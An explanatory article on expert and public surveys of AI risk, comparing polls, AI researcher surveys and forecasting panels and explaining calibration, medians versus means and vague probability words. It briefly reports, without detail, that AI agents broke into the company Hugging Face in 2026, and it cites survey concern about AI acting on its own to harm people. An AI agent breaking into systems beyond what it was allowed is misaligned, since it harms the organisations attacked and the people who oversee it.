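# Expert surveys on AI risk, and how to judge whether public concern is too high or too low

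## What does it mean to say that concern about AI is too high or too low?

Surveys of AI risk measure how likely people think artificial intelligence is to do serious harm, and how much that concerns them. Polling firms survey the general public. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments and panels in which domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, answer alongside superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions resolved within a year or two.

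The groups give very different estimates of the risk. In a June 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), the median US adult put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 15%. A few months later, AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.4% and domain experts put it at 3%, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

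The public might worry too much about AI, or the forecasters might worry too little, but both claims are ambiguous because "worry" and "too much" could each mean several different things.

### Probability, worry and demand for action

"Concern" about AI can mean a belief, a feeling or a demand for action. The belief is a claim about the world, such as that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction. The feeling is worry, and people who agree on the 5% can worry a lot or hardly at all. The demand is a view about what governments and companies should do, such as regulate, pause or spend money.

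The Rethink Priorities poll happened to measure all of them in one sample of 2,407 people. Alongside the median of 15%, an estimated 68% of US adults worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A journalist could get an alarmed public, a calm one or a politically determined one out of the same sample by choosing the question. (Part of the gap comes from the wording, since the worry question was about daily life and the other two were about extinction.)

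A person's probability estimate, worry and demand for action can each be wrong independently of the others. A nervous flyer may know the exact odds of a crash and still worry too much. A homeowner may believe that his house has a 30% chance of flooding this decade, when the true figure is 3%, and still not buy insurance that would be worth its price at 3%. His probability estimate is too high, but his demand for action is too low.

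Psychologists have long disagreed about how closely people's ratings of a risk match their desire to reduce it. Sjoberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, found that ratings depended mostly on the probability of harm, and some respondents rated the risk of catching a cold at least as high as that of getting AIDS. Their demand for risk reduction depended instead on how severe the consequences would be. Slovic (1999), in *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?*, replied that this contradicted a large literature in which perceived risk strongly predicts the desire to reduce it. He blamed Sjoberg's design, arguing that respondents take "risk" to mean probability when researchers ask about trivial outcomes. Research on the COVID-19 pandemic mostly supports Slovic. *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* reports that people who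 saw a higher risk from the virus also took more precautions and supported government measures more.

Still, people who think a harm more probable don't always worry more about it or demand more action, and sometimes they worry or demand less. Lund, Nordfjærn and Rundmo found that younger adults gave higher probabilities of transport accidents than older ones and worried more about injury, yet demanded less risk mitigation. *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing* found that respondents who thought infection more probable worried very slightly less, and that the expected impact on individuals was by far the strongest predictor of worry. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine ways in which humanity might end. 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end it, but only 42% were concerned about one, while 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do so and 46%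 were concerned about it. Across a population, perceived probability, worry and demand for action usually seem to rise together, but nobody can safely infer one from another.

People who see high risk in AI do not necessarily want it restricted. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found that, across nine countries, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses, contrary to the study's preregistered hypothesis. One possible reason is that some respondents fear AI because they think it is powerful, and want their own side to have it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether respondents thought current regulation was adequate, so two people with the same fears could want different laws.

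Expert surveys have the same ambiguity. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might choose those words because they think a scenario is likely or because they think it would be disastrous, and that the data can't be used to tell which. A ranking of "top concerns" is therefore a poor guide to what experts think will happen.

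### A ladder of outcomes

"Concern about AI" is also ambiguous because people may be concerned about different outcomes. Most survey questions are about one of four outcomes, listed here in rough order of severity.

| Rung | What counts |
|---|---|
| Job disruption | AI removes or worsens many jobs; surveys set no common threshold |
| Major harm event | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage |
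| Global catastrophe | Within five years, more than a tenth of those living at the outset die |
| Extinction or disempowerment | Humanity dies out, or suffers a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over its future |

The two middle definitions come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute report on one wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the US public. With about eight billion people alive, a global catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the minimum for a major harm event.

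The rungs are partly nested. Any global catastrophe that AI causes is also a major harm event, and extinction would be both, so a consistent person can't consider the more severe of these outcomes more likely than the less severe over the same period. Disempowerment is an exception, because people could lose control of their future without dying. Job disruption, the bottom rung, is another, because it could be severe even if none of the other outcomes happens. Expecting job losses across the economy also differs from fearing for one's own job. Gallup (2026) reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, whereas the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans worried about losing their own job or hours.

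A person can overestimate one AI risk and underestimate another, so a single verdict of "too high" or "too low" may not describe their concern accurately. There are signs that this is true of the American public. In the LEAP survey, the public gave a major harm event by 2050 a 35% chance, well below the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%. But the public's estimate for extinction was 15%, far above the superforecasters' 0.4%. These figures come from different samples and years, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the superforecasters are roughly right on both questions, the typical American is not worried enough about an AI disaster that kills fifty people and is too worried about one that kills everybody.

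Words like "catastrophic" can cover very different levels of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 experts, reported at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. The median LEAP expert, even assuming rapid AI progress, gave only a 1% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030. The two panels may disagree much less than it seems, because the 272 experts used a threshold such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The $100 billion figure is the one that defines a major harm event, and LEAP asked about roughly 800 times as many deaths.

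### Where the numbers come from, and how to score them

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from people with relevant knowledge. It can be as simple as a questionnaire that each researcher fills in once. Saeri and colleagues used a more elaborate form, the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw what their peers had written, and could revise their answers. This procedure removes misunderstandings and some of the influence of status, but it does not make the results accurate. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

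Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are more accurate.

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each estimate the probability of the same ten events. A says 10% every time, B says 50% every time, and one of the ten events happens.

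- For A, the event that happened contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and each of the nine others contributes (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The total is 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.09.
- For B, every event contributes 0.25, whichever way it went, so the Brier score is 0.25.

A said 10% and one in ten occurred, which is perfect calibration. B said 50% and was too high by a factor of five.

A's success need not reflect any insight. The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. If one in ten such events had happened before, A could have quoted the base rate without reading anything about these ten. A forecaster with knowledge of the events would have singled out the right one, and giving it 50% and the others 5% each would have scored about 0.03. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe, so any base rate for it depends on which other events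 someone considers similar.

The ten events in the example make it fairly clear that B was wrong, but they are too few to show whether the true probability was 5%, 10% or 20%. If B's 50% had been right for each of ten independent events, one or none would have happened only about 1% of the time. Exactly one would have happened about 32% of the time if the true probability were 5%, 39% if it were 10% and 27% if it were 20%. The Brier score is also lenient towards people who ignore small risks, unless there are a great many forecasts to score. Someone who said 0% ten times would have scored 0.10, barely worse than A, despite ruling out the one event that happened.

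### Median and mean

Surveys summarize hundreds of answers with one number, and using the mean instead of the median can triple the reported level of concern. If five people put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median (the middle answer) is 5%, while the mean (the sum divided by five) is 16.2%. If the most pessimistic person's answer rises from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 23.2% and the median doesn't change.

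Those five answers are invented, but they reproduce a real result. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment, with no time limit. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A headline can honestly use either figure. The median is the middle respondent's answer. The mean is the probability to act on if every respondent is equally likely to be the one who is right, and in that case a minority who answer 60% should affect the result. Neither figure shows how the answers are distributed. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the mean was 26% and the median was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

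### Four standards for "too high"

Public concern about AI can be too high or too low by four standards. People's probability estimates can be compared with outcomes, compared with the views of better-placed judges, or checked for internal consistency. Their demands for action can be judged by what would be lost by acting or not acting. Worry has no standard of its own, and about the best anyone can do is ask whether it is in proportion to the probability estimates and the demands for action.

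The most convincing way to judge forecasts is to compare them with outcomes, where those are available. The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts from its 2022 tournament on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. It found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. This test hardly works for extinction. Extinction would be more informative than survival, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten points out that if humanity is still here in 2100, that will be little evidence about whether 3% or 0.4% was the better forecast. Survival has a probability of 97% under the first forecast and 99.6% under the second, so someone who began by thinking each equally likely to be right would end up giving the lower one a probability of only 50.7%.

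Without outcomes to check against, we can compare the public's views with those of people who are better placed to judge. The results on those 38 questions are a reason to do so. But the better-placed groups differ by a factor of more than seven on extinction from AI, and there is a reason to doubt each of them. Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the researchers they surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament's organisers credit superforecasters with a record over short time horizons, but the forecasts in question run to 2100.

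We can check whether people's concerns are consistent with each other without knowing the future. In the YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more likely than a broader one that contains it. That is a little harsh, because the rule applies to probabilities and these people were reporting feelings. Even when people give probabilities that contradict each other, we can conclude only that at least one is wrong, not which one or whether it is too high or too low.

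The cost of acting or not acting differs from the other three standards because an estimate can fail those and still lead to the right decision. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, notes that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require mitigation. Much smaller probabilities can justify a measure if it is cheap enough. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $200 billion. Counting only the money, it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. Someone who believes the probability is 15% when it is really 1% has overestimated the risk fifteenfold, but buying the safeguard is still the right decision. If the true probability is 0.1%, buying it leads to an expected net loss of $800 million.

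## How worried is the public, and about what?

Most Americans are wary of AI, and when pollsters ask whether it could destroy humanity, more than half take the possibility seriously. Several pollsters asked about this in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and just after the heads of some AI companies called for slower development.

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, from the Russian news site 72news.ru, reports that another 15% saw a very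 small risk and 7% saw none.

Quinnipiac University got a higher number when it asked how concerned people were. In its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said somewhat or very likely, and that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

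More people worry about humans misusing AI than about rogue AI, though. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people misusing them.

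The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, has been asking a milder question for longer: whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" leaves people more concerned, more excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 US adults surveyed were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone who dislikes chatbots in schools and someone who expects extinction would both answer "more concerned".

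Other survey questions show a range of worries. Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more Americans expect AI to erode people's creative thinking and relationships than to improve them. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% are uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who are comfortable. Pew published that result on 29 October, but it comes from the June survey. *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Văn hóa, reports Gallup's 2026 finding that 27% of US workers worry that technology will make their job obsolete, double the share in 2017. It also reports Gallup's finding that 41% of Americans have little or no confidence in large technology companies, up from 32% a year earlier.

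Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) draws on interviews with 42,151 adults in 36 other countries between February and May 2026, alongside the US surveys. Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that 40% of adults in the median high-income country were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% in the median middle-income country. Enthusiasm was rare in both groups, at 14% and 13%. The groups differed more over jobs, with 55% in the median high-income country expecting AI to reduce them over 20 years, compared with 36% in the median middle-income country. People in middle-income countries were also much more likely to have heard nothing about AI (28% against 9%), so unfamiliarity may partly explain their lower concern.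 GZERO Media (2026) describes a similar pattern in another multi-country survey, in which the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society and Nigeria had the most positive.

### Pew's survey of the public and AI experts

Pew has also asked the public and people who work on AI the same questions. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the population.

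There is no register of AI experts to sample from, so Pew compiled a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024 and emailed those it could find in the United States. Participants had to confirm that they lived in the country and that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so the experts could include ethicists who have never trained a model. Pew did not weight the experts' answers and says they represent only those who responded.

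| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
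| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI in general, but they worried as much about bias and false information. About one in ten in each group thought AI would be good for elections. The groups mostly agreed on regulation, and both worried more that the government would be too lax than that it would go too far. Experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62%, against 33% of the public), while the public was more likely to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

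The gap between experts and the public in the first row may partly reflect who becomes an expert. Experts know more about AI, but they have also chosen to work on it, and people who expect a technology to do harm are presumably less likely to make a career of it. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. Since the overall figure was 56%, about three-quarters of the expert respondents must have been men. With equal numbers of each, the expert figure would have been about 50%, still more than 30 points above the public's, so the sex ratio explains only a small part of the gap. Experts' views also varied by employer, with 60% of those at universities having little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, against 39% of those in the private sector.

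The public is still more pessimistic than optimistic about AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years and 40% expected it to be bad, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

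### Worry and priority

People who say AI worries them when a pollster asks about it may still care more about rent. Pollsters usually measure priority by asking people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. But much of the evidence on where AI ranks comes from lists that pollsters wrote, and different lists give opposite impressions of how high it ranks.

In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans how much they worried about sixteen national issues. Healthcare ranked highest, with 61% worrying a great deal. Respondents could not choose AI because Gallup had not listed it, so its absence is weak evidence for the conclusion SmarterArticles draws from it, that Americans don't volunteer AI as a concern.

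Chapman University included AI for the first time in its annual survey of American fears, which questioned 1,221 adults in April 2026. The Greek site Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics, which put it third, behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and a new world war (58%). AI harming the economy came seventh, at 49.7%. The exact ranks don't mean much, because third and seventh place were only 2.2 points apart, less than the margin of error for a sample of that size. Respondents could also say they were afraid of every item on the list.

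The same is true of questions about what the government should do. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also wanted economic growth and less environmental harm, but respondents didn't have to choose among these goals. Quinnipiac's question came closer to posing a trade-off, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

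People's behaviour suggests that concern about AI is more widespread than intense. Only about 300 people joined a February 2026 march in London that its organisers called the largest ever held on AI safety, according to SmarterArticles, and Tech Newsday reports that 49% of Americans now use chatbots. But people who believe in a danger may stay at home because they think protesting is useless. One truck driver told the Associated Press that he feared for his job and worried about where AI was heading, but that he could do nothing to control it. The polls show that many Americans worry about AI when asked, but not how many would name it as their top worry, or mention it at all, without a prompt.

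### What "somewhat likely" means

People use the same words for very different probabilities. A headline saying that most Americans think AI is likely to destroy humanity may therefore mislead readers into thinking that most put the chance above 50%. In 1951 a board of US intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had approved that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

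The word "risk" makes the problem worse because it can refer to severity as well as probability. A surgeon might reasonably call a 5% chance of death a significant risk, though a forecaster wouldn't say that about a 5% chance of rain. So some of the 20% who told Public First that AI posed a "significant" risk to humanity could have had a 5% chance in mind, and others 50%.

Comparing two earlier polls gives a rough idea of what Americans mean by "somewhat likely". In April 2023, 44% told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Two months later, Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage, and the median answer was 15%. If the 44% were roughly the people who would have given the highest percentages, the least worried of them may have meant something like 20%. That estimate is unreliable because the two questions and samples differed, but some people evidently use "somewhat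 likely" for chances below 50%.

Percentages are harder to misread, and they make the public sound calmer, since few people would describe 1%, the most common answer to Rethink Priorities, as "likely". (Percentages aren't perfect either, since some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea.)

### A Harvard audience

Asking for a number doesn't help much if the people answering are unusual. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys given to the audience before and after the talk. Of the about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys.

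The main question was taken from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers and was about the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven bands, each with a verbal label. The 5% to 20% band, which would include the median American's 15%, was labelled "unlikely". Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, labelled "roughly a coin flip". The researchers' median had been 5%.

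The added instruction probably raised the audience's answers somewhat, but most of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend an evening talk with that title. The answers to another question also suggest this. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% agreed with the same statement, and a 2023 national poll in which 70% of voters did. Few of the audience were undergraduates, so the students are only a rough comparison, but a reporter could have presented either the 93% or the 40% as what people at Harvard think.

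Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain why estimates were high before the talk. At that point, people who had read a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who had read little.

Afterwards the median was one band higher, at 60% to 80%, but a median on this scale can only move by whole 20-point bands. Using the midpoint of each band, the mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, while 29 went up and 6 went down. The increases were concentrated among newcomers, and none of the ten self-described experts went up. Some people may have changed their answers out of politeness or social pressure, since they had just spent an hour on the case for alarm. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The result is decent evidence that a talk can change what newcomers say straight afterwards, but almost no evidence of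 how concerned the general public is.

### Did the summer of 2026 change minds?

American concern about AI rose sharply after 2022 and then stopped rising. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each year:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
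| Republicans and leaners | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and leaners | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It has barely changed since, because opposite shifts in the two parties have offset each other. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Younger Americans have also grown more concerned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share at 55% among adults under 30, and finds that concern among older Americans rose mostly in the first two years after 2021. In Sweden, the share among adults under 35 rose from 24% to 45% in a single year.

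Pew last polled in June 2026, so its data can't show whether the Hugging Face breach in July or the warnings in September affected public concern. Quinnipiac provides the best available test because it asked the same question in March and September. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. Comparing two ordinary polls can easily miss a shift of three or four points, but it would probably have revealed a large rise in alarm. However, the question was about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

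Views on the pace of AI don't show a rise either. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in the poll published on 8 October. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", whereas nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 75% in February and 65% in October. People who would have told Pew they weren't sure probably told AP-NORC that the pace was "about right", which would lower the October share without any change in views.

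Public views on the pace of AI development depend heavily on the options a poll offers. Public First found that 48% favored pausing development and 31% favored continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Public First also asked about a pause in other countries, where support was probably 50.8% in Britain, 48.3% in France and 45.1% in Germany. 72news.ru presents these figures as the shares who see a risk from AI, but its US figure of 47.7% matches support for a pause, not the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk.

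On extinction itself, SmarterArticles says that September's warnings "did move the numbers", and cites the 63% in the Public First poll. That is 10 points above the 53% in YouGov's October 2025 poll, but this comparison treats a "moderate risk" as equivalent to "somewhat likely". Counting only the people who said "significant" or "almost certain" gives 37%, which would be a fall of 16 points. In an August 2023 YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans already said that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. About as many told Quinnipiac three years later that the possibility concerned them.

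## What risks do AI researchers report in surveys?

AI researchers also take the possibility of disaster seriously, though they disagree widely about how likely it is. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. AI Impacts published that result in September 2026, during the public argument about slowing AI down, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, long before the Hugging Face breach.

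### One survey, four times

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions, so the four rounds can reasonably be treated as one repeated study. Its staff email every author they can find who recently published at selected leading venues. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the later rounds covered five conferences and a journal. Researchers don't have to be eminent to qualify, and the median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years.

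| Round | Venues | Replies | Response rate | Outcome in question | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | Extremely bad | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052 | 10% | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave probabilities for how well high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would turn out. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts has kept that question, and the median was 5% again in 2023. But a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences as the 2016 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had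 a median of only 2% for the same outcome.

According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round of its survey and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies, leaving out people it had invited by mistake.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, which overstates how much concern grew. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can stay at 5% until about half of them say 10% or more, and then jump. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, according to Grace and colleagues. In 2024, 51% did so across all three versions of the question. The mean for the main version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and some of that rise could be due to a change in who answered, since the response rate fell by a third.

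The question also covers more than extinction, so a researcher who answers 10% might mean a 2% chance that everyone dies and an 8% chance that humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. People often drop this distinction when they repeat the figure. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who described the researchers' median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that presented the 5% from the 2023 round as the chance of extinction alone.

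The researchers' answers vary so widely that neither median represents a typical view. In the 2024 answers, the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%. About three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%, which is already a large risk when the outcome is losing the human future, so the commentator Hanania slightly overstates the disagreement when he concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that "the field can't agree on anything". But he's right that there is no consensus for an outsider to defer to.

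Agreement among estimates wouldn't necessarily make them reliable. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the survey question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas the human answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' estimates are presumably similar because the models were trained on much of the same text, some of it about these surveys.

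In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In 2024, AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%, and 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

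In the survey, 83% of researchers said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Extinction was not their top worry.

### 24 risks and a lower threshold

AI Impacts asked about the worst outcome without specifying what would cause it. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study that instead asked experts how much harm each of 24 risks would do by late 2030. The risks ranged from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. For each one, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

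"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A risk could therefore be catastrophic without killing anyone. The financial threshold is high but not unrealistic, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage.

The study's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, assumes that governments and companies keep up their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists the probabilities for the five risks that the experts considered most severe:

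| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% |
| Concentration of power | 18% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%. So the experts thought fairly ordinary precautions would help a good deal. This finding got less attention than the figure of 18.

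The count of 18 depends on a 10% line that Saeri and colleagues describe as a reference level for comparing risks, and they warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it. They also suspect that some experts focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and that the thresholds for different kinds of harm aren't equally severe. For example, they suggest that authoritarian lock-in may belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. The percentages are means, so they aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts' median.

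The study's forecasts for 18 separate risks don't determine the chance of at least one catastrophe, which could be anywhere from 21.5%, the chance of the likeliest one, to something much higher. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* must therefore be wrong when it reports that the experts saw "a 10 per cent chance that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm". If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But they aren't independent, because one event could fulfil several of the forecasts. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

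### Who answers, and who is missing

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take a survey in 2024 didn't respond. If researchers who fear AI are more likely to respond, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is.

The leader of the survey replies to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with data from 2023. She points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders to bring in people with no special interest in the subject. A response rate of 15% isn't unusual for such a large mailing, and a similar survey of AI researchers by University College London had a response rate of 4%. A low response rate makes bias possible but doesn't show that there is any.

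To look for bias, AI Impacts checked whether sceptics gave up when they reached the questions about extinction, and found that 95% of those who answered anything got to the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out had all been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. Among those invited, women were about a third less likely than average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the group. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower response rate makes researchers look less worried than they are.

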